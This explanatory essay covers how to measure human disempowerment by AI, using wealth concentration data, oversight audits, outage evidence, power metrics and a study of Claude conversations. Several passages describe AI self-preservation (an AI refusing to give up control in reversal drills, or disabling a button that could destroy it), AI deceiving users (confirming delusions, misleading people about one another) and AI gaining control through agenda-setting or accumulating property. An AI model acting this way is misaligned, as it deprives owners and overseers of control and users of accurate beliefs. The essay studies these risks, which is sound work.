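A company's owners can replace an AI manager, but half of American households own almost none of the country's companies. This matters less while most people live on wages. If AI made most human work worthless, ownership would become the main private claim on what the economy produces, and people without property would depend on governments, charity or relatives.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare capital with carrots to explain why ownership matters more as wages shrink. Two firms produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because carrots account for so little of the country's income. Capital already accounts for a large share of income, and wealth has been more concentrated than income in every time and place on record.

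### What a smaller labor share does to the bottom half

A group's share of all income depends on what it earns, what it owns, and how income divides between labor and capital:

Group's share of income = labor share × its share of wages + capital share × its share of capital income

Suppose the poorer half of households earns 20% of all wages and 2.5% of capital income. With a labor share of 55%, it receives 0.55 × 20% + 0.45 × 2.5%, or about 12% of all income. If the labor share falls to 15%, it receives about 5%, even though its shares of wages and capital income are unchanged.

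Current data can replace two of these assumptions. The official labor share is 52.7%, and the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026) puts the bottom half's share of household financial assets at 2.2%. The last column below shows how much total output would have to grow for the bottom half to earn as much as it does now.

| Labor share | Bottom half's share of all income | Growth in output needed to keep its income unchanged |
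|---|---|---|
| 52.7% (now) | 11.6% | None |
| 30% | 7.5% | 1.5-fold |
| 15% | 4.9% | 2.4-fold |
| 0% | 2.2% | 5.3-fold |

If automation increased output tenfold while the labor share fell to 15%, the bottom half would be about four times richer than today. It would still be disempowered in relative terms, because its share of income would be less than half what it is now.

The bottom half's 20% share of wages is still an assumption. If it were 15%, the bottom half's share of income would fall from about 9% to 4%. The Fed ranks households by wealth, so its bottom half includes some well-paid people, such as young doctors with student debt. Financial assets are also an imperfect guide to capital income because they include bank deposits, which often pay little. The bottom half owns only 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Corporate Equities and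 Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

The richest 1% hold 36.5% of financial assets, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026). If they also receive 36.5% of capital income, their capital income would rise from 17% to 31% of all income as the labor share fell to 15%, not counting any earnings from work.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is a top wealth share. Statisticians rank households by net worth (what they own minus what they owe) and divide the wealth of the richest group by the total. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports the Federal Reserve's figures for the second quarter of 2026. The top 1% had 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share since the series began in 1989. The next 9% had 36.4%, the next 40% had 28.8%, and the bottom half had 2.3%.

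Wealth is also concentrated within the top 1%. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) finds that the average household in the top 0.1% is worth about $204 million, 7.7 times as much as the average household in the rest of the top 1%, up from 6.2 times at the end of 2019.

The Gini coefficient summarizes the whole distribution in one number:

G = average gap between two randomly chosen households / (2 × average wealth)

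The Gini coefficient for wealth is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one household owns everything. Assuming each household has the average wealth of its group in the Fed's figures, the Gini is about 0.75, which matches the American figure Trammell and Patel cite. The average gap between two random households is therefore about one and a half times average wealth. The Gini for income before redistribution is 0.42. For company shares it is at least 0.9, because the top 1% own about half of them and many Americans own none.

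The Herfindahl index is better suited to assets that belong to a few organizations, such as AI computing power. It adds up the squares of the owners' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If four cloud companies each own a quarter of the chips, H is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by H gives the equivalent number of equal owners, here four. If one company owns 70% and the other three own 10% each, H is 0.52, equivalent to about two equal owners.

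Data on who owns AI chips are much worse than data on household wealth. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the large AI supercomputers it tracked, up from about 40% in 2019. About three quarters of the tracked computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China. The sample covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and the 2025 figures are already old because the industry is growing so fast.

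A complete list of chip owners could still mislead, because many AI developers rent their chips. If the four cloud companies rented all their chips to one developer, H would be 0.25 measured by ownership but 1 measured by use. If each company rented to 25 different customers of equal size, H measured by use would be 0.01. Neither measure would show who owned the cloud companies, whose shares might belong to one family or to millions of pension savers.

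### How much of the record is stock prices

Changes in stock prices explain much of the recent rise in the top 1%'s share of wealth. Megaw's *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (2026) reports that American household wealth rose by a record $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, and that stocks accounted for $10.7 trillion of the increase. Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, after an AI-driven rally, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

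Suppose total household wealth is 100, of which 33 is in stocks, and the top 1% own 32, including half of the stocks. If share prices rise by 20% and nobody buys or sells anything, the top 1% gain 3.3 and the other 99% gain 3.3, so the top 1%'s share of wealth rises from 32% to 35.3/106.6, or 33.1%. If prices fall by 20% instead, it drops to 30.7%.

The top 1%'s actual share of net worth rose from 31.1% (St. Louis Fed, *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, 2026) to 32.5% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Investors' expectations of AI profits could produce a rise of that size before AI had taken over any work, and a stock market crash could reverse it while AI was taking over more. Trammell and Patel add that automation might lower share prices while raising dividends, in which case the owners' share of wealth could fall while their share of income rose.

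The Fed's method also limits what these figures can show about AI. The Fed surveys households every three years and uses the results to divide quarterly national totals among groups, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. For quarters after the latest survey, it has to forecast how the groups' holdings have changed. For example, the *Distributional Financial Accounts* contained no direct evidence of how the pandemic had affected the distribution until the Fed added the 2022 survey.

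The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that the data are based on the assumption that every group holds the same mix of stocks. The data therefore cannot show whether the top 0.1% own more of the AI companies than other rich people do.

Wealth shares have changed a great deal without AI. According to Kiowa County Press' *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*, the top 1% had 22.5% of wealth in 1990, and the economist Thomas Piketty, who uses different methods from the Fed, estimates that they had nearly half in 1928 and 1929. The bottom half's share peaked at 4.1% in 1992 and fell below 1% after the housing crash, because most of its wealth was in mortgaged homes.

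### The case for runaway inequality

Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would raise inequality far above any level on record. They build on Piketty's argument, in his 2013 book, that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless strong redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than the poor, and they can earn higher returns because they can afford better managers and have access to more investments.

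Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. This limited how much inequality the accumulation of capital could cause. Robots that could use capital without human workers would remove that limit.

If capital received all income and everybody owned the same mix of assets, the Gini for income would rise from 0.42 to 0.75, the Gini for wealth. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to building robots. Shares would become more valuable, and stakes in young AI companies even more so, but few people own either. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini for income could reach about 0.95. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa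 in 2014.

It would stay at that level only if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses. Otherwise, small differences could compound into large ones. Suppose one family earns 10% a year on its capital and reinvests nine tenths of that, while another earns 8% and reinvests half. Their fortunes grow by 9% and 4% a year, so if they start equal, the first family is about ten times as rich after 50 years.

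Investors' returns could differ because many of the fastest-growing companies are private and accept money only from large investors. In the United States, private firms held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel's example was the AI company xAI, which the sultan of Oman could invest in but an ordinary retirement saver could not. xAI later became part of SpaceX, which then sold shares to the public, so ordinary savers can now invest in it. But early investors had already made large gains, and CT Mirror (2026) reports that the share sale made the world's richest man even richer.

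The essay's main remedy is a progressive tax on capital. Nearly every country would have to take part, since robot factories could move to wherever taxes were lowest without having to find workers there.

### Returns, saving and taxes

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a lot. He doubts it would reach 100%, because people stop adding machines when another one would not earn enough to cover its own loss of value and compensate savers for waiting to spend their money. AI chips go out of date quickly, so Albrecht supposes they lose 30% of their value a year and savers want a 3% return on top of that. Capital would then keep growing forever only if the yearly return on one more machine, before depreciation, stayed above 33% however many machines there were.

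The worked example used earlier for the labor share, in which σ is 2 and α is 0.4, shows what this means. With one unit of labor, the return on another unit of capital is:

A × (0.16 + 0.24/√K)

With A at 1, the return on capital starts at 40% when K is 1 and would fall toward 16% if K kept growing. But accumulation stops when the return reaches 33%, at a K of about 2, where capital receives 48% of income. If AI tripled A, the return would never fall below 48%, so capital would grow without limit and its share of income would approach 100%.

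Albrecht calls the outcome in which labor's share falls to zero a knife-edge, but in this formula it happens for any A above about 2.1. His doubts are more persuasive if land, energy or some other scarce input keeps returns falling. He also points out that most estimates of σ are below 1, though these come from economies where machines could not replace most workers.

Ownership would matter as an indicator even if capital's share of income did not reach the disputed 100%. If it stopped at 70%, which Albrecht considers possible, the bottom half's share of income would still fall from 11.6% to 7.5%.

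Albrecht also objects to the capital tax. Suppose savers insist on a 4% return after tax, and the government takes a fifth of all returns. Investments must then earn 5% before tax, so people build fewer machines, workers have less equipment to work with, and wages fall. The capital stock shrinks more when machines can replace workers more easily. An international agreement would stop capital from moving abroad but could not stop savers from spending their money instead of investing it.

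This is a serious objection while most people live on wages, but it weakens as wages shrink, because the government can pay out what it collects. With a labor share of 15%, a 10% tax on capital income would raise 8.5% of output. If everyone received an equal share, the bottom half would get 4.25% of output, more than the 3% it would earn in wages. It would gain even if its wages disappeared, unless the tax shrank the economy considerably. In *Dos Capital*, a review of the debate, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort in an economy that rich, provided that people could still collect it.

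Other economists would tax consumption or land instead. Tom Holden, whose reply Mowshowitz discusses, thinks inequality in consumption is what matters, so he favors taxing consumption. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out in equal amounts, would not discourage saving in an economy that runs on capital alone. Albrecht mentions that Basil Halperin suggests taxing land, which owners cannot move or produce less of. However, Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive at most about 5% of income, which limits how much a land tax could raise.

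These taxes could have similar effects on living standards but very different effects on influence. A household living on a monthly payment can decide what to buy, but it cannot vote on a company's directors, and a later government could cut the payment. Trammell and Patel therefore want to redistribute capital itself, so that both power and income stay widely spread.

### Owning without controlling

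People who own capital do not always control it. Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, argues that property gives its owner political power only if it is "discretionary property", which the owner can freely invest. Many people's largest financial asset is a pension, over which they have little discretion.

American pension wealth is spread more widely than shares are. In defined-contribution plans, where the pension depends on how the savings perform, the top 0.1% hold 1.2% of the money (St. Louis Fed, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026) and the rest of the top 1% hold 10.6% (St. Louis Fed, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements*, 2026). The top 1% therefore hold about 12% of this money, compared with roughly half of all shares and mutual funds. Savers choose from a menu of funds, but the fund managers usually vote the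 shares.

Index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, let small investors cheaply own part of hundreds of firms, while giving a few fund managers a great deal of voting power. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three largest index fund managers cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. If millions of savers moved their money from individual shares into these funds, voting power would become more concentrated, but the wealth data would still show ownership as equally dispersed.

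Founders can have the opposite advantage, with a larger share of the votes than of the company. If a founder owns 13% of a company and has ten votes per share while everyone else has one, the founder controls 1.3/(1.3 + 0.87), or about 60% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg is in roughly this position at Meta. The other shareholders own most of the company but cannot outvote him, so a Gini coefficient for Meta's shares would greatly understate how concentrated its control is.

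Household wealth does not include state funds. Suppose a country's households own half of its capital and a public fund owns the rest. If the richest 1% have 40% of household wealth, they own only 20% of the country's capital. The fund gives citizens influence only if they can vote out the government that manages it, as Norwegians can.

Trammell and Patel briefly consider a state that owns everything and lets AI entrepreneurs compete to run it. Citizens would receive money, buy what they liked and vote, but would make no decisions about production. Nobody would have private wealth, so there would be no inequality in it.

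### Assets that AI controls

Concentration measures compare people with one another, so they can rise without AI gaining any power. If ten families bought every American company and personally chose what each one produced, the top share would approach 100%, but most people would have lost influence to other people rather than to AI. The measures can also stay low when AI does have power. If every citizen owned an equal share of one fund that held all the country's companies, the Gini coefficient for capital would be zero, even if AI made decisions that none of the owners understood.

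Jan Kulveit, *Gradual Disempowerment*'s lead author, expects the human share of capital to fall toward zero. Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel assume without argument that people will keep owning the capital. If the law allowed AI systems to hold property, those instructed to maximize returns might eventually accumulate most of it.

The LessWrong essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* uses the aristocracy as a historical example. Landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force. New kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, earned far more than land, and landowners did not own enough of them. Diversifying might have preserved their position, but the fastest growth often happens in new firms that outsiders cannot easily invest in or judge.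 Today's index funds have the same limitation because they mostly hold companies that are already large.

One commenter replies that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, although others note that many noble families lost everything. Another argues that the comparison fails if AI systems are loyal. Loyal AI would be like giving aristocrats who owned a given fraction of the capital the same fraction of industrialists and workers, all devoted to enriching them. This seems right, and it means the outcome depends much more on whether AI serves its owners than on how much they own at the start.

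The aristocracy's decline was also easier to see than a transfer of control to AI would be. Industrialists could own factories in their own names, so anyone comparing fortunes would have noticed them overtaking the landowners. AI systems cannot own property, so whatever they come to control will still belong on paper to a person, company or other institution.

| Arrangement | Whose wealth it is in household statistics | Who might really decide |
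|---|---|---|
| AI runs a company with human shareholders | The shareholders' | The AI managers |
| AI invests a pension fund's money | The savers' | The AI, within the fund's rules |
| AI administers a charity's endowment | No household's | The AI, following the founder's instructions |
| AI has the password to a cryptocurrency account | Its creator's, if they report it | Whoever can move the money |

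The last arrangement has already existed in a mild form. In 2024, a chatbot called Truth Terminal promoted a cryptocurrency online and accumulated tokens that were at times worth millions of dollars. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, managed the accounts, so it was reasonable to treat the tokens as his. If only the chatbot had had the passwords, he might still have owned the tokens on paper but been unable to spend them.

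Trammell and Patel expect endowments and family trusts to hold a growing share of wealth, partly because some can commit to spending slowly for generations, and AI may be better than human trustees at keeping that commitment. Heirs might receive income from such a trust without any right to change how it invests.

The Federal Reserve divides all household wealth among the top 1%, the next 9%, the next 40% and the bottom half of households, so their shares always add up to 100% and AI's share is always zero. If household wealth were 100 and the top 1% owned 32.5, AI systems might take effective control of 30 of that 32.5, leaving the owners unable to sell those assets or change how the AI uses them. The Fed would still report a top share of 32.5%, a record, even though the top 1% would control only 2.5 of the 70 that people still controlled, or less than 4%.

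## Direct tests of human control

A direct test of human control gives people a chance to exercise control and records what happens. For example, owners could try to sell their assets or overrule the AI that manages them, to find out whether they still can. Wealth statistics cannot show this. Very few direct tests have covered AI-run businesses, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, airport security, labor disputes and computer failures.

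### Planting errors among the approvals

Many companies let AI make recommendations that a person has to approve. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override such recommendations and how much time they have to decide. Both are easy to record, but the override rate is hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers at two banks each reject 1% of an AI's loan recommendations. At one bank, 1% of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch them all. At the other, 10% are wrong and the reviewers catch a tenth of them. The override rate is the same, although the reviewers at the second bank have much less control over its lending.

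*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending reviewers cases that they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. Suppose an auditor mixes 50 recommendations known to be wrong with 950 known to be right, and the reviewers reject 5 of the 50. They caught 10% of the errors, but with a sample of only 50, their long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. The auditor also has to count how many correct recommendations they reject. If they reject 95 of the 950, also 10%, their decisions are no better than chance. If they reject only 10, they are about ten times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, so they can partly tell the two apart, even though they miss most of the errors.

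Airports have run audits like this for many years. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Fox News (2015) reports that 501 of about 830 security officers at Orlando's airport failed this test in one month, although a spokesman said they did better the next month.

Medical studies show how far wrong advice can sway experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These figures are not a good estimate of what happens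 in hospitals, because real systems make far fewer mistakes and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

An AI can also mislead people by leaving something out. In another study in the same review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% without it and 39% with it. An audit that planted only false alarms would not detect this problem.

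The result of a test with planted errors depends heavily on how convincing the errors are. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The rate was 92% (23 of 25 cases) when the physician thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but 34.8% (8 of 23) when the physician thought at least one did. A company that planted only obvious errors could therefore find that its reviewers caught most of them, even if the same reviewers would accept most errors that sources seemed to support.

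*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives an apparently much lower figure for medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. However, the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. If the AI had wrongly contradicted a correct judgment in 100 of them, the experts would have given in 38% of the time. Rates from different audits are comparable only if the denominator is the number of errors that people had a chance to catch.

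A poor result would not show that AI was the problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they were told it came from a human expert as when they were told it came from AI. To judge whether AI made a difference, auditors would need to know how often the same reviewers caught colleagues' mistakes before AI was introduced.

Reviewers can also sometimes recognize the planted cases. Screeners who rated a sample of the airport images found visible artifacts in 24% of them. People tend to miss rare things, so planting many errors makes reviewers more alert. This is good for safety, but the audit then overstates how many errors they would catch on an ordinary day.

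### Reviewers who notice but cannot act

A reader replying to the LessWrong post agrees that planted errors would catch many failures, but objects that they miss the institutional reasons oversight fails. Staff may spot a mistake and say nothing because they worry about liability, or the organization may respond too slowly. Sánchez describes how physicians might be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one.

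*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally reviews decisions but lacks the time, evidence, authority or incentives to review them properly. It recommends explicit tests of reviewers' power, with a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and measurable ways to override the system.

Auditors could partly meet the objection by following each planted error through the organization. Suppose reviewers notice 40 of the 50 errors and report 12, and managers stop 5. The score would be the same if reviewers had noticed only 5 and managers had stopped them all, but the causes would be different. Better training might help reviewers who overlook errors, but it would do little for those who notice errors and have learned to keep quiet.

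Approval audits also cannot detect what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, in which AI decides which options reach the people who choose. A manager might compare three suppliers and pick the best without knowing that the AI had removed a better fourth. To test for this, an auditor could add to the AI's search an option that clearly meets the manager's needs and check whether it reaches the manager. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

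### Strikes and boycotts

Strikes and boycotts give a rough measure of how much influence people still have as workers and customers.

In 2023, the United Auto Workers went on strike against the three Detroit carmakers for about six weeks. General Motors estimated that it lost $1.1 billion and the production of about 95,000 vehicles, and the union won raises of 25% over four and a half years. By contrast, when about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had stayed at work kept well over half of scheduled flights running.

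A simple way to compare strikes is:

Dependence on workers = percentage of output lost / percentage of workers absent

If 40% of a company's workers strike and output falls by 30%, the ratio is 0.75. If the same strike ten years later reduces output by only 4%, the ratio is 0.1, and the workers have lost most of their bargaining power even if their pay has not changed. But the controllers lost because other people could do their jobs, so a low ratio is evidence that AI is displacing workers only if AI did the strikers' work. The ratio would also fall in a company whose owners had automated production and still controlled it completely.

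Another difficulty is that unions choose when to strike. If workers strike only where they expect to win, the remaining strikes may look as effective as ever, even if workers elsewhere have given up on striking.

Boycotts provide similar evidence about buyers. In April 2023, many American conservatives stopped buying Bud Light because of its promotion with a transgender influencer. Within about two months, Modelo Especial had replaced it as the country's best-selling beer, and the American revenue of Bud Light's brewer fell by 10.5% in the second quarter. The boycott shows that buyers could still hurt a large company, but many of them did so by switching to another beer. Choosing between brewers takes much less influence than changing what the economy as a whole produces.

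### When the software stops

Computer failures show whether people can take over work that computers normally do. In March 2019, a ransomware attack disabled much of the computer network at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer with about 35,000 employees. Many plants switched to manual operation, and the worst-affected division was back to about half its normal output within days. The attack still cost the company around $70 million.

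A failure that hits many companies at once is more informative, because researchers can compare how the companies cope. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its software for assigning crews could not catch up. Its main rivals recovered sooner. The difference reflects how well each airline could work around the failure, although Delta may also have had more affected computers.

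Neither failure involved AI making decisions. A closer case is Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the data protection authority ordered restrictions. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with others in Europe. Their first analysis, of about 8,000 people, found that the Italians' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered. Their later analysis, of more than 36,000, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The effect seems to depend heavily on the sample and the measure. It is also a weak guide to the present, because AI did far less of a programmer's work in 2023.

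Short failures mostly test whether people can cope until the system returns, while a longer absence would also test whether they still have the skills to work without it. Sánchez reports figures from four Polish endoscopy centers that introduced AI to help find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centers introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to show a lasting loss of skill. If the effect is real, though, a hospital could lose some of its ability to work without AI soon after adopting it.

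However, being unable to operate without AI is a bad general test of disempowerment. Most factories stop in a power cut, but their owners still control them. Similarly, a company that cannot process a million orders without AI may only have become more productive. A better test is whether its owners can change the decisions, for example by switching to another AI system or returning a product line to human managers.

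Owners could test their control directly by giving an order that the AI has advised against, such as closing a profitable warehouse, and independently checking whether the company carries it out, how long that takes and what it costs. Boudreaux writes that the attempt might fail because the AI might not give up control, people might no longer have the skills, or removing the AI from everything it runs might be too expensive. Only a refusal by the AI would be direct evidence that it was in charge, but owners who could not afford to remove it might be just as powerless.

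### Power as a range of goals

All of these tests examine a few specific things that people might try to do. A more general approach is to define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and then calculate it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed such a definition to study whether AI systems would seek power, but it applies to people too. Roughly:

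Power = average, over possible goals, of the best result an agent could achieve

Suppose each possible outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to a person, depending on what they want. With only one outcome available, they get 1/2 on average. With two, they can pick the better one and get 2/3 on average. With n outcomes they average n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before. The average depends on which goals are included, so removing an option doesn't lower it if the person wouldn't choose that option under any of those goals.

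The definition also assumes that people choose perfectly. A control panel with 99 buttons, each producing a different outcome, scores 99/100. But if nobody knows what the buttons do, a person can only press one at random and gets 1/2 on average, the same as with no choice. The LessWrong post raises this objection with its example of a remote control with unlabeled buttons. The objection matters for AI because people could keep the legal right to change thousands of settings they do not understand.

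Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, address this by using a person's actual chance of achieving each goal, given what they know and how well they choose:

Power in bits = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

C₁ is the chance of achieving one goal, C₂ the chance of achieving another, and so on. Squaring gives more weight to goals that people can achieve reliably. Suppose a person could have any of eight goals. One is to leave things as they are, and each of the other seven has its own button on a panel. If the buttons have labels, every chance is 1, ignoring a small discount for delay, and the person has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Without labels, the chance of achieving each of the other seven is 1/7. The sum of the squares is then 1 + 7 × (1/7)², or about 1.14, so the person has only about 0.2 bits.

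Under this measure, extra options can reduce power. Suppose someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular alternative. Their power falls from about 2.4 bits with 19 options to 1.5 bits with 100, because they make more mistakes.

The calculation needs a model of how the world responds to what people do, and nobody has a good enough model of a whole economy. It can also give a high score to people who depend completely on AI. If an AI reliably carries out any of eight different requests, its user scores 3 bits. The user would score 0 bits without the AI if they could then achieve only one of these goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest allowing for a small chance that the AI will start acting at random or against people, which would lower the score of anyone without an alternative to it.

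More simply, Moon and Boudreaux measure who has to agree before a group can decide. They call a group that can settle a matter by itself a decisive coalition. On a hypothetical board of five that decides by majority, any three members form one. If two of the five members are AI systems, the three people can still outvote them. If three are AI systems, they can decide everything without a person, and the two people need at least one AI system's vote to decide anything. Control of the board would have passed to the AI systems, although the number of AI members would have risen only from two to three.

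Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring a minimum level of human participation in decisive coalitions for important matters, such as military decisions or critical infrastructure. This would give people a formal veto, but an approval audit would still be needed to show whether they ever used it thoughtfully.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

A person can have many options and still act on false beliefs or against their own values. *Who's in Charge?* studies this problem in consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A chat usually doesn't show whether someone is disempowered in this sense, so the paper mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated this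 potential in each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". In a check, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

The most common severe problem was a risk that Claude would distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, they showed signs of having acted against their values, such as regret over sending a message Claude had written. These figures probably miss many cases, since people who regret following advice may not return to say so.

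Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The cause is unclear, but part of the increase could be because different people were leaving ratings or because users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential more often than average. This is a problem for the LessWrong post's suggestion to ask people whether they feel disempowered, because people may be happy with the exchanges that most distort their judgment.

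None of these rates can be applied to the economy, because the study's definition of disempowerment deliberately leaves out how much a person can affect the world. A worker who had lost all bargaining power but understood the situation and acted on their own values would not count as disempowered. Less than 1% of conversations on software development had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% on relationships and lifestyle, but AI could take over software development without distorting any programmer's beliefs or values. The study also covers only one company's chatbot, and the rates may differ for other companies' models and users.

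### Combining the measures

Each measure covers only part of human influence, so it could help to show several on one dashboard. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, and Stanford's Transformation Tracker does something similar for explosive growth. Direct tests of control would be harder to include. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) note in *The Agentic Economy* that comparable worldwide data on people overriding AI do not yet exist. They also report their indicators separately, because a single index could hide differences between them.

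Suppose an index averages scores from 0 to 100 for household incomes, approval audits and reversal drills, and all three start at 60. A few years later, incomes score 90, audits 80 and reversal drills 10. The simple average is still 60, although people have almost lost the ability to reverse decisions. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, falls from 60 to 42 because a very low score lowers it more than it lowers the simple average.

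Which method is better depends on whether one kind of influence can replace another. Citizens who lose their jobs but own the machines and can replace the managers may not need much bargaining power as workers. In that case, an index that reacted strongly to the loss of one kind of influence would raise a false alarm. The ability to reverse decisions seems much harder to replace, so its loss should probably trigger a separate alarm.

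How to weigh one person's power against another's is also a value judgment, which data cannot settle. Heitzig and Potham's measure has a setting for how strongly to protect the people with the least power. At a setting of 2, if one person drops from 1 bit of power to none, no gain to three others who started with 1 bit each can make up for the loss. At a setting of 3, even gains to seven such people cannot make up for it.

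Thresholds are even harder to choose. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists finding the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised among Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities. Nobody has observed an economy passing such a point, so an alarm can't be calibrated on past cases. Researchers can still estimate how often it would go off while people are in control. The results from radiologists and airport screeners suggest that many organizations would fail an approval audit today. If 40% of companies failed under ordinary growth and 80% under disempowerment, one company's failure would raise the estimated probability of disempowerment from 10% to only about 18%.

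Changes in drill results over time would be more useful than a fixed pass mark. If a company took two days to return decisions to people one year, two weeks the next and two months the year after, its owners would have a warning while they could still act. The company could decide in advance how long is too long and what it will do if a drill exceeds that limit, since managers who depend on the AI will have reasons to raise the limit later.

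Any measure with consequences gives people a reason to manipulate it, so it stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). If a regulator required reviewers to override 5% of AI recommendations, the reviewers could reject 5% at random. A company that had to pass reversal drills could keep a small team that only practiced for them. Surprise tests by outsiders would make such manipulation harder, especially if the planted errors changed each time.

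The risk is greater if AI systems themselves pursue the target. Heitzig and Potham designed their measure as a goal for AI, and they think an AI pursuing it would behave well in many ways, such as asking for confirmation before doing something irreversible. But they also expect that it might mislead people about one another when this helped people achieve more goals, and that it would often disable a button that could destroy it, because people would have less measured power without its help. They recommend that AI pursue the measure only moderately, since the measure almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power.
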